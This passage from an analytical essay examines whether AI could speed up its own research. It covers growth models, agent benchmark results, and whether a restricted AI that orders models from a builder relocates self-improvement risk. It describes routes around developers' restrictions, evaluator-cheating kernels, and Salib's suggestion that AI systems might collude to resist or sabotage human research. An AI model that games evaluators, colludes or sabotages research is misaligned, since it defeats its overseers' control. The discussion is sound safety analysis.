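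One reason to think the gap is closing is that newer models do better on nearly everything, including work with no exact score. Within 24 hours on the speedrun, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 19%, while Opus 4.8 closed 16% and Opus 5 closed 36%. Part of the improvement was in research skills, such as knowing when to distrust a result, which should be useful in other research too. Kinniment and colleagues also found progress on tasks that are hard to score.

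In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's everyday work, such as planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. In November, Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. None of the six models in the November test fully met Epoch's standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

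On balance, the evidence suggests that the gap is closing in running experiments and judging their results. The evidence is much weaker for originality, since the agents in both Epoch's and Prime Intellect's tests relied on known methods. Epoch plans to repeat its test with newer models. A model would show clear originality if it matched a human method published after its training data ended, on the same budget and without inflating its results.

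## When gains in training efficiency compound

A faster kernel or a better optimizer frees computing power that developers can use to search for the next improvement. Whether the gains die out or build on one another depends on how much each one helps to find the next. Simple formulas give the threshold between these two outcomes, but researchers disagree about which side of it AI research is on, largely because the measurements are poor.

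### A sum that stops and one that doesn't

Suppose a first discovery lets the same chips do a share $g$ more training. The spare capacity goes back into the search and leads to a second discovery worth a fraction $p$ of the first. If the same fraction applies to every later round and $p$ is less than 1, the total gain approaches

$$g + gp + gp^2 + \cdots = \frac{g}{1-p}.$$

Let $g$ be 1%, about what Google saved in training Gemini. With $p = 0.5$, the rounds bring 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total approaches 2%. With $p = 0.9$, it approaches 10%. If $p$ is exactly 1, every round brings another 1%, so the total grows without limit at a constant pace. If $p$ is above 1, each round brings more than the last. With $p = 1.1$, the first ten rounds add up to about 16% and the next ten to about 41%.

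If a discovery never reaches the search, as with the band-gap predictor, $p$ is zero. For Meta's advertising kernels it is close to zero.

Percentage gains can be added while they are small, but larger ones have to be multiplied, so companies express them as compute multipliers. In the investor video that Willison transcribed, Anthropic's Tom Brown describes a model that takes 100 units of computation to train. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units would train the same model, or the full 100 would train one that used to need 400. Brown says that multipliers stack, and he expects Claude to find them faster and faster, eventually by itself.

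If efficiency multipliers combined perfectly, a fourfold and a twofold improvement would together make training eight times as efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether a set of well-known improvements combined this way in small language models. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the improvements together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, presumably because some of them fix the same weaknesses. Anthropic's multipliers may overlap less, but the company has not published them.

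### The growth model

Nobody can observe $p$ directly. Economists who study research use a model with quantities that they can at least partly estimate:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the level software has reached, for instance how much more a unit of computation achieves than it did at the start. $E$ is research effort, and $dA/dt$ is the rate of progress.

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda = 1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $\beta = 1$ and constant effort, $A$ rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth has halved by the time $A$ doubles. A higher $\beta$ makes percentage growth fall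 faster.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. But suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or in other words if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. This ratio plays the part of $p$: effort that stays 1% higher eventually raises $A$ by about $r$%.

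If $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 1.2$, then $r$ is 0.83 and each doubling of $A$ takes 15% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the tenth takes almost 16 months. Progress continues because the AI researchers keep working, but it keeps slowing down.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case in which progress accelerates. They use $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, averages from three fields of AI research. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

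That timetable depends on the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, not only on their ratio $r$. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate each other's work. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.36$, $r$ is still 1.39, but a tenfold speedup takes about 44 months. By then the software would have to be more than ten million times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 360 times in the case of Chan and colleagues, and it might well reach a physical limit first.

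### What the estimates say

Eth and Davidson (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that fully automating AI R&D could lead to accelerating progress through better software alone. They compared how fast software had improved in various fields with how fast research inputs had grown. Davidson and Houlden (2025) followed with a model in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* that also includes the initial speedup from automation and how far software is from its limits.

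Two related studies are Erdil and colleagues' *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), which Epoch AI published. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the results and adds a new one.

| Source | Based on | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |
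| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of $r$ are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The data are also crude. For example, Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, which would make them too low.

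Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the simple model lets enough weak researchers replace a brilliant one, whereas no number of first-year students would match Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore argues that progress will accelerate only if AI keeps getting more research out of each unit of computation on tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well tasks can substitute for one another, automating half of them could raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90% would raise that limit to about 370-fold.

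The condition on human-only tasks looks easier to meet than the one on efficiency. On recent trends, its ratio is 3.45, well above the required 1, while the ratio for efficiency is 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations. This figure is not the probability of acceleration, because the ranges only reflect how much the published evidence varies. The pace of efficiency gains is the most useful thing to measure, since it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

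Most of this work is about a future in which AI does nearly all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop can already sustain itself without more people or chips. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7. For the loop to sustain itself, they calculate, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported becoming four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains.

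This conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times for all parts of training together. In the same formula, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% gain per point. On the other hand, if Anthropic's staff had only doubled their productivity, the gain would be 4% per point. The gain per point has probably also been rising, so an average over more than a year may understate the current figure.

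METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, but this does not settle whether AI self-improvement can sustain itself. It can only if progress would keep accelerating without additional staff and chips, and leading AI companies have been adding both all along.

### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

Automated researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If a laboratory has enough chips to run a thousand experiments a month, having ten times as many researchers can help it choose those experiments more carefully but not run more of them.

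Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. In their main model, labour replaces it easily enough that a fixed supply of chips would not prevent acceleration. But a fixed supply could prevent it if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms would not remove that bottleneck by themselves, because they make experiments and full-scale training more efficient in the same proportion.

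Both sides can point to the search for Lion, which found its rule on tiny tasks but needed larger ones to pick it out.

The history of AI raises a related doubt. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms made pre-training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its main statistical model left out improvements that change how performance scales with model size and data, because Ho and colleagues found little sign of them. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by removing known improvements from a small modern network. This explained a factor of less than ten, and they estimated from the literature that improvements they had not tested would contribute another factor of less than ten.

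Most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct came from two changes that improve efficiency more at larger scales. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. When they trained both, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a fairly easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They extrapolate that at 2023 levels of computing power, even early transformers would be 352 times as efficient as LSTMs. The other change corrected how developers divided computation between larger networks and more data, which improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

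Together, these two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gains on a logarithmic scale. However, the largest transformer in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation extends far beyond the model sizes tested.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the apparently steady invention depended on a growing supply of chips, and an AI with a fixed supply would improve more slowly than past progress suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, developers would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent, and they might find some.

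### What each kind of discovery adds

Speeding up a single kernel can add little to such a loop. The kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up took roughly 5% of Gemini's training time, by the earlier estimate. Suppose every round of search makes it another 1.23 times as fast. The first round saves 1% of the original training time and the second saves 0.8%, because the kernel has less time left to save. The savings form the geometric sum with $p = 0.81$, so over all rounds they total the kernel's original share, roughly 5% of training time.

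In practice, gains from faster kernels won't keep compounding, because the chip's peak speed limits them. A kernel that already uses half of the chip's capacity can at most double in speed. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares the share of peak chip speed that large training runs achieved and finds that it varied less than twofold over six years. Much of the engineering only made up for the extra communication in larger clusters.

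Faster kernels for running models may matter more than faster kernels for training them. In Tadepalli's model, the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently they run, so AlphaEvolve's faster attention kernel would affect that number more directly than the tiling rule did.

A better optimizer can be used in every later training run, including the small runs that test a search's next candidates. If it cuts the computation each run needs by 10%, the search can test about 11% more candidates on the same chips. How much of this saving remains at full scale depends on the optimizer. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over simple gradient descent was about the same at every size they tried, whereas newer optimizers have lost much of their lead on larger models.

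The easy improvements also run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, where each 1% of speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour. An AI agent found its first improvements for much less, but its progress roughly levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, and newer models have kept making progress on such tasks for more than a week.

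Gains may also come in spurts, because AI is better at improving some parts of training than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to speed up while AI works through the parts it can improve, then to slow as the remaining parts dominate.

A better search method raises $p$ itself, which matters most when $p$ is already high. With a first gain of 1%, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the eventual total from 2% to 2.2%, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10% to 20%. To raise $p$, the new search has to find ideas that the old one would have missed, because a search that is only faster exhausts the same ideas sooner. The learned optimizers that trained one another at an increasing pace in 2021 may have had a $p$ above 1 for a while, though only on a fixed set of tasks.

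### How long a round takes

Even with $p$ above 1, the pace depends on the length of each round. With $p = 1.1$, the gain per round doubles about every seven rounds. Doubling takes about two weeks if a round takes two days, as AlphaEvolve's search for cache rules did, and nearly two years if a round takes three months.

Three months per round is realistic when each round requires a new large model, since Chan and colleagues report that the longest training runs can take that long or longer. In their example, the third doubling of software efficiency would take less than three months, and the ninth about two weeks. Progress could not stay on that schedule if every step had to wait for a full training run. Developers could keep improving an existing model through post-training, or use the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach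 can go.

Chips take longer still, because factories and data centres take years to build. A better circuit design helps the search only once chips that use it are running, which is why the growth models above keep the supply of chips fixed. But better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this slower loop adds to the software loop, so together they could sustain an acceleration even if better software alone could not.

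## Does delegating model-building remove the risk or move it?

The loops described so far run through chips, software and people, and no single part has to understand the whole. An AI that knows only chemistry could therefore belong to one. In five steps, the argument that delegation merely relocates the risk runs:

1. The restricted AI needs good models to do its job.
2. Good models need a capable builder.
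3. A capable builder has the knowledge of machine learning that developers withheld from the AI.
4. The AI can direct the builder.
5. Therefore the AI and the builder together can improve themselves, even if the AI alone cannot.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four stated premises, because an improvement must also get back to the AI or the builder. The argument needs a fifth premise, that some feedback path is open. The four stated premises also hold for only some orders.

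### How well the premises hold

The restricted AI needs new models for most chemistry research, though developers could put off that need for a while by giving it a fixed library of finished predictors and no builder. The library would be enough for screening familiar kinds of compounds, but not for studying a property it didn't cover. Someone would then have to request a new model, and if a person must always do that, the AI can work only as fast as people make requests.

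The weakest premise is that good models need a capable builder. In Cobelli and Sanvito's band-gap experiment, a fixed program trained a random forest every time, and all the gains came from better descriptors. No request could make such a program design a learning algorithm. The premise becomes more plausible as the requests become more ambitious, for example when the AI needs an agent that plans experiments. But a builder may also be far more capable than the task requires. The agent that wrote the band-gap descriptors ran on GPT-5.5, presumably because a general model was easiest to use.

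A builder can have machine learning knowledge in more than one sense. A program that tunes settings contains knowledge that people put there, but it can apply that knowledge in only one way. VeLO is similarly limited, since it can only train networks. A language-model agent can use what it knows for any purpose that someone describes to it, and the argument depends on this kind of builder. Withholding machine learning knowledge from the builder would not fully solve the problem, since AutoML-Zero started from simple arithmetic and arrived at backpropagation, although it took a great deal of computation to rediscover something small. Even agents that know the literature did badly when Epoch AI asked them for a new training method, so a builder in 2026 is more likely to improve an AI by applying known methods than by inventing one.

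*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a good reason to withhold the knowledge anyway. A system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks, or pass that information to other systems, whatever code they use among themselves. Drexler also argues that if developers train a system with access to an efficient outside tool, and press it to save resources, it will not develop the same ability inside itself, so it will have to call on an identifiable tool whenever it needs that ability.

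Drexler's point suggests that giving a chemistry AI a model-builder could help keep it ignorant of machine learning, though he does not discuss this case himself. Training would give the AI little reason to work out machine learning for itself, and people could monitor all its requests for models in one place. Drexler's own example is a system that organises food production. It would be expected to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might set off a warning. Similarly, an order for a general-purpose optimizer would stand out among orders for band-gap predictors.

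This kind of monitoring is limited because the topic of an order may not reveal how the builder fills it. For example, AlphaEvolve redesigned a training method to solve a problem in pure mathematics.

That leaves the AI's ability to direct the builder, which ignorance does limit. An AI that has never heard of optimizers can't request a better one by name, and AlphaEvolve's users needed a working program to start from and often months to find the right way to score results. But this protection weakens as builders improve. Drexler lists interpreting requests, suggesting implementations and asking for clarification among the tasks of an advanced AI development service. A builder with those skills could respond to the complaint "my alloy simulations take too long" with a faster kernel or a new training method. The AI's ignorance would then put little limit on what the builder makes, though it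 would still limit how well the AI understands the result.

### Three versions of the chemistry order

In the mildest version, the builder returns a random forest that predicts band gaps. The developers chose the general aim of finding new semiconductors, and the restricted AI chose to predict band gaps as a step toward it. Adding the forest to the AI's toolchain makes the AI better at chemistry, but neither the AI nor the builder gets better at making models. The only feedback path is through the product, since a better semiconductor might one day go into faster chips. That would take years and involve many laboratories and factories.

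Here, keeping the AI ignorant works as the developers hoped. The AI cannot plan its own redesign, and a band-gap predictor does not help it do so. It also cannot judge how the random forest was trained, but it can compare the predictions with laboratory measurements, which is what matters for this order.

Now suppose the AI keeps choosing poor experiments. It has records of 1,000 past choices and how they turned out. It sends 800 of them to the builder, asks for a model that chooses better, and keeps the other 200 as a test. On those 200, the AI's own choices were good 60% of the time, and the new model's are good 75% of the time. The AI can compare them just by counting. From then on, it leaves such choices to the new model. Next it orders a model to read the chemical literature, and then one to decide which models to order.

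The developers chose none of these goals, although each serves the aim they set. The AI uses the models it orders, and after a few rounds they make most of its decisions, even though its own parameters never change. One of these models decides what to order next. Improving that model lets the AI get better models from the same builder, including a better version of the one that decides what to order. The gains would probably level off in time, because the builder doesn't change and can extract only so much from the AI's records.

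In this version, withholding machine learning knowledge still prevents the AI from designing the new parts or choosing how the builder trains them, but it also removes a safeguard, because the AI can't inspect the parts properly. A machine learning engineer would want to know how the planner behaves in cases unlike the 800, and whether it might have picked up an objective of its own. The AI can't check either, and can tell only that 75 is higher than 60.

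The last version, outlined in the first section, can happen without the AI aiming to improve itself. While filling the band-gap order, the builder finds a better optimizer and adopts it. The AI chose only a chemical goal. Whoever runs the builder chose to let it keep such discoveries, or gave it an aim that favours them, such as filling orders efficiently. The discoveries mainly improve the builder itself, but they can also improve the AI indirectly if its developers retrain it with the same optimizer.

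Because of its ignorance, the AI can't ask for such an improvement by name or plan around it, but the improvement can still happen. A human chemist who placed the same order would have set off the same process. So it is slightly misleading to say that delegation moves this risk into the builder, because the risk was already there before the AI ordered anything. Delegation can still increase the risk by sending the builder more orders, and more data to learn from, than human customers would. Whether the builder's gains then die out or build on one another depends on the growth condition in the previous section.

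The relocation argument therefore fails for the band-gap predictor but fits the planner well. For a builder that improves itself, the argument overstates the role of the restricted AI, because any other frequent customer could take its place.

### Whether building AI counts as self-modification

Participants in a discussion on Arbital disagree about whether an AI modifies itself when it commissions its own planner without editing its own code. The discussion is on the page about known-algorithm non-self-improving (KANSI) agents, which reflects the thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

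A KANSI agent would be the first AI powerful enough to change the world's course. Its makers would build it from algorithms that people understand, and it would not extensively modify itself. Its advantage might come simply from running on an enormous computer cluster. The page's example is an agent that solves protein folding and builds nanotechnology while people continuously monitor its processes and every problem it tries to solve. Several hard safety problems, such as limiting the AI's dangerous abilities and keeping its design stable, would then become much simpler.

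Developers who did this would give up whatever self-improvement might have added, and nobody knows how much that is. If it is a lot, a less cautious project could reach the same goal first. This is one reason MIRI does not limit its research to such designs.

The page also warns that intending to build a non-self-improving AI is not enough. People cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic differently, so they made calculators out of the objects around them. An AI that thinks very differently from how it would prefer to think might likewise build a tool outside itself. Its makers would have to supervise it constantly and might still miss some cases. The planner in the chemistry example is such a tool, and the AI did not even have to invent it, because its developers had supplied a service that builds such tools on request.

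In the comments, a critic rejects the page's central distinction, seeing no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems designing and implementing AI. (The archived discussion omits the participants' names, but the critic is probably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.) The critic argues that researchers already use powerful software to do AI research, that the software will improve, and that eventually people will have nothing useful to add. Depending on the tools, people could understand and control the resulting systems better or worse. If people can control an agent that does not modify itself, the critic does not see how self-modification changes the problem.

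The critic suggests that Yudkowsky may fear AI will become extremely good at designing AI while remaining much worse at helping people control it. People would then need a method of control that keeps working on each new generation without help from the systems that designed it. This problem comes from the tools' uneven abilities, so it would arise even if the tools posed no danger. Developers could refuse to use the tools and progress more slowly, but that would require close coordination or a single project that takes over the world. The critic thinks this approach is doomed unless the world becomes convinced that the situation is extraordinarily dire.

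An AI might also design new AI on its own initiative, which seems to be what a ban on self-modification should prevent. The critic answers that people have already lost by then, because their AI is doing things they do not want. The ban matters only if progress is so fast that a small failure in a careful project can produce a rival powerful enough to threaten the whole project.

Yudkowsky, who apparently wrote the reply, agrees that uneven abilities are the worry and gives reasons to expect them. He compares making AI more capable to fuelling a rocket, and thinks aligning AI is harder. Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, improved itself somewhat but left every problem of control to Lenat. Yudkowsky sees natural selection's creation of humans as a similar case. He thinks it extremely probable that algorithms which create other algorithms will help with control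 "not at all".

The critic thinks this goes too far. A program can often test by experiment whether one algorithm works better than another, but it may take a person to tell whether a system is under control. Human feedback is expensive and gives the search a vaguer target. That would give people a comparative advantage in control, but it wouldn't mean that AI can't help. If control is simply harder than capability, AI that speeds up both leaves their relation much the same. The critic grants that frequent redesigns force control methods to keep up, so it helps to stay with one design for longer, but considers this a matter of degree. If people can control one year's AI systems, using those systems to help design the next year's does not make control much harder.

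The experiments with research agents suggest, as Yudkowsky argues, that agents would help less with controlling AI than with building it. Agents do far better when a program can score their work quickly and exactly, and nobody has such a score for control. But the experiments did not test work on control, so they can't show that agents would be no help with it.

Neither side discusses a builder whose customer is a restricted AI, but this arrangement would probably widen the gap. The customer can score chemistry but not control, so unless people add their own tests, every order rewards the builder only for better chemistry.

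A related page, Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, proposes leaving much of the problem to AI. It argues that an AI that reasons as well as a person can also judge a system's reliability as well as a person can, so people gain little by working out in advance how AI can improve itself safely. A restricted AI is an exception, because its developers have deliberately made it worse than people at assessing machine learning systems. Either the builder would have to assess its own work, or people would have to.

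Yudkowsky's reply also suggests asking whether people still understand the algorithm after a change, which is a more useful test than asking whose code has changed. He does not count gradient descent adjusting a neural network's weights as the worrying kind of self-improvement, because the algorithm stays the same and people still understand what is going on. A builder that switched from AdamW to Lion would pass this test, since anyone can read Lion's three lines. A builder that switched to VeLO would be training with a rule that even VeLO's designers had to study from the outside. The planner is a harder case. It resembles another commenter's example of an agent that starts with features people gave it and gradually replaces them with better ones it has found. People may easily follow each replacement without understanding the accumulated result.

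### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler agrees with the critic that self-modification is the wrong thing to look for, but he draws a more hopeful conclusion. He describes AI research as many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips, none of which requires a system that can do everything. As AI takes over more of these tasks, progress speeds up, and the better methods help automate the remaining tasks faster. The result is recursive improvement without any agent rewriting itself. Drexler sees agents as products of this process rather than its drivers.

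Drexler separates the systems that develop AI from the systems that use it. An AI that designs aircraft does not need to contain the machinery for building AI, and neither does a restricted chemistry AI. He thinks developers can usually improve such an AI better from outside, by collecting data from many running copies, using it to train an upgrade in a central development service, and testing the upgrade before distributing it. He thinks it is a mistake to treat self-modification as the default model of improvement.

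That arrangement is another feedback path for the restricted AI. Copies of it in a hundred laboratories could send in their records every night and receive a better version every month, without any copy understanding machine learning. The developers choose the goal and install each upgrade, so they can also stop the process. Drexler's model supports the relocation argument's claim that a whole system can improve even if none of its parts understands how, but he disputes that the danger lies there.

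One of Drexler's reasons is that basic research produces algorithms and designs, which have no effect until someone builds them into an application. He argues that such research could run fast and with little human involvement if people carefully manage the applications. Another reason is that "stable systems build stable systems". The builder produces a fixed model for a definite purpose, and people can test the model at length before they use it. Drexler also expects strong optimization to keep components on task, because pressure to save time and memory leaves none for pursuing other goals.

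Drexler's argument about spare capacity offers less reassurance about simple exploits than about elaborate hidden plans. By his account, the pressure he describes removes activities that both use a lot of resources and are irrelevant to the external objective. Cheating an evaluator raises the score and often takes few resources, so the same pressure favours it. The GPU kernels that returned their input unchanged, for example, were very efficient.

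Drexler's separation of research from application is stronger, but it blurs when the application can itself request new models. In his account, people guide the development of each application because they know what they want from it, and he regards this guidance as part of the job rather than a burden. He also allows one service to be the client of another. A restricted AI is a client of its builder in this sense, and in the planner example no person specifies what the planner is for. Drexler does not examine this consequence of delegation. It suggests that the safety of his model comes less from dividing the work among services than from having people decide what the services should produce.

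Drexler acknowledges that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and that the same development services could be used to build the self-improving agents he wants to avoid. In 2019 he also expected fundamental innovations and the choice of what to search over to depend on human insight for some time. The results of Epoch AI and Prime Intellect fit that forecast so far.

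### Withholding other kinds of knowledge

Besides machine learning, developers could leave out an AI's knowledge of itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes an AI that knows a great deal about the world but has no concept of itself. It would learn by predicting missing pieces of data, much as a language model does. It might read news about a computer in Mexico and never realize that it is running on that computer. Byrnes argues that such a system would not manipulate people or try to preserve itself, because it would not know that it exists or can affect anything.

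People would have to query it indirectly. To find a cure for cancer, they would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure in the next ten years, and then try that scenario's treatment themselves.

Byrnes's most interesting claim for the relocation argument is that his oracle could improve itself recursively if people asked about it in the third person. They would describe this type of system to the oracle and ask how scientists might improve it. The oracle would answer as it would about any other machine, and people would build the result.

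Byrnes's oracle may know all about machine learning, but it lacks knowledge of itself and needs someone else to supply the goal. The restricted AI may know what it is and lack only the method for building a better one. A second party can fill the gap in either case, which is a reason to doubt that ignorance in one component can secure a whole system. Byrnes does not make this comparison himself. He counts the need for a person in the loop as a disadvantage of his design, though a smaller one than it first appears. He expects this kind of improvement to be quite safe, provided that people can verify that the oracle has no concept of itself and that its suggestions are not manipulative.

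Byrnes presented the idea as preliminary brainstorming, and commenters doubted that anyone could build such an oracle. One objected that nobody can tell in advance whether training will produce a system without a concept of itself, and Byrnes withdrew one of his examples in response. Another had worked at a company that removed enough personal details from its advertising data to meet the legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Developers who try to remove machine learning from a chemistry corpus face the same difficulty, because a system may be able to reconstruct the missing material from the rest.

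The same commenter recalled a program that won a competition by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine ran out. It had no information about the other programs and found the move by chance. Byrnes considers such accidents much easier to contain than deliberate plans. That seems right for a single program, but a model-builder tests thousands of candidates and keeps whatever works. It could find an improvement to itself by chance too, even if it had no model of itself.

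Other proposals restrict an AI to science. Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview of ways to build safe advanced AI describes one called STEM AI, which would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. It leaves out human beings to avoid the dangers of an AI that models people. But machine learning is a mixture of mathematics and engineering, so a STEM AI could learn it unless its developers excluded it separately. It might then be very good at designing its successor, even if it were poor at manipulating its supervisors.

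### Whether an AI would want a better successor

All of this assumes that an AI with access to a builder would use it to become more capable. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a sufficiently capable AI would often have good reason not to. People fear advanced AI because it might pursue goals that conflict with theirs and be better at achieving them. An AI that creates a more capable AI, or turns itself into one, faces the same danger. Salib says that words such as "want" and "fear" can be read as metaphors for how an AI behaves.

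Salib argues that an AI cannot count on copying its goal into a successor, because training does not reliably instil the goal it rewards. In his example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal, because that is how it earned its rewards. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient than bending them, and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the developers' measure, but the first AI has created a powerful competitor for metal.

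Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger, and to align an improved version with its own goals. Salib expects recognising the danger to come first, because an AI needs only to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be good at machine learning research. Aligning the improved version is harder still. If the abilities arrive in that order, AI progress should pause at about the human level, at least if the AI has any say, and people would have time to solve alignment first.

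A model-builder could change that order, although Salib does not consider the case. His argument relies on the same AI having both the expertise to improve itself and the understanding to be afraid. A restricted AI can get the expertise from outside before it understands the danger. In Salib's scheme, an AI that gains the ability to improve itself before it can recognise the risk does so until it recognises the risk.

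Filtering could make this worse. The evidence that training can instil the wrong goals comes from machine learning, so developers who remove that literature would probably also remove the best reasons for caution. The builder would then restore the AI's ability to improve but not those reasons. The AI might still be wary of replacements, since a chemist who knows nothing about neural networks can suspect that a successor may have other priorities. But in the planner example, the AI makes a series of small purchases that each make it better at chemistry, and it never has to decide whether to create a successor.

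Salib's argument also faces objections when applied to ordinary AI. Education and medication could alter people's goals, but few people refuse them for that reason. Some improvements, such as faster hardware, seem to carry little risk of changing an AI's goals, and Salib accepts that these are safer. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may also prefer to build its own successor, even if it is unsure what goals that successor would have. And a simple goal might be easier for an AI to pass on than complicated human values, in which case the AI systems that people most want to hold back would be the least hesitant to improve themselves.

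The argument matters even less when people make the decision. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model because researchers asked it to, and Anthropic hopes Claude will find compute multipliers by itself. Salib recognizes that competition might drive improvement even if no individual AI wanted it. He suggests that AI systems could cooperate to resist, perhaps by showing one another their code, and could even sabotage human research to stop dangerous progress. That would itself be a serious loss of control.

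Salib's argument may not apply to a model-builder. He is responding to the classic picture of an AI that acts rationally to achieve its goals, and in a footnote he sets aside narrow systems, unaware of their own situation, that people use to improve AI. He calls them "a serious danger" and wants any attempt to build them closely scrutinized. AutoML-Zero and the search that found Lion were such systems. They had no goals that a successor could threaten, so they had no reason to avoid building one.

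## Limits that could be placed on the model-builder

If a model-builder won't limit itself, people have to limit it. The simplest way is to give the restricted AI a less powerful model-builder.

### Four grades of builder

Builders differ in what they must know, in whether anyone could turn them on their own code, and in what they return.

| Builder | What it must know | Could it work on its own code? | What it returns |
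|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu, such as a random forest or a pretrained predictor | Only the methods that people built into it | No | Predictions or a fitted model |
| Tuner, such as auto-sklearn or AutoGluon | A list of components and the settings each one allows | No, though someone could have it tune its own settings | A fitted model that runs inside the tool's software |
| Program search against one score, such as AutoML-Zero or AlphaEvolve | Basic operations, or whatever its language model knows | Yes, if its search space can express that code and someone supplies a score | A program |
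| General agent that does machine learning engineering | Machine learning, programming and how to run experiments | Yes, if it has access to the files | Models, code or changes to other software |

TabPFN and TabICL, the pretrained predictors on the fixed menu, are fairly new neural networks for working with tables. They take a table of examples with known answers and predict the answers for new rows directly, without searching for a suitable method. A restricted AI could use one as a frozen file of weights that never writes or selects a learning algorithm.

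### What a weaker builder costs

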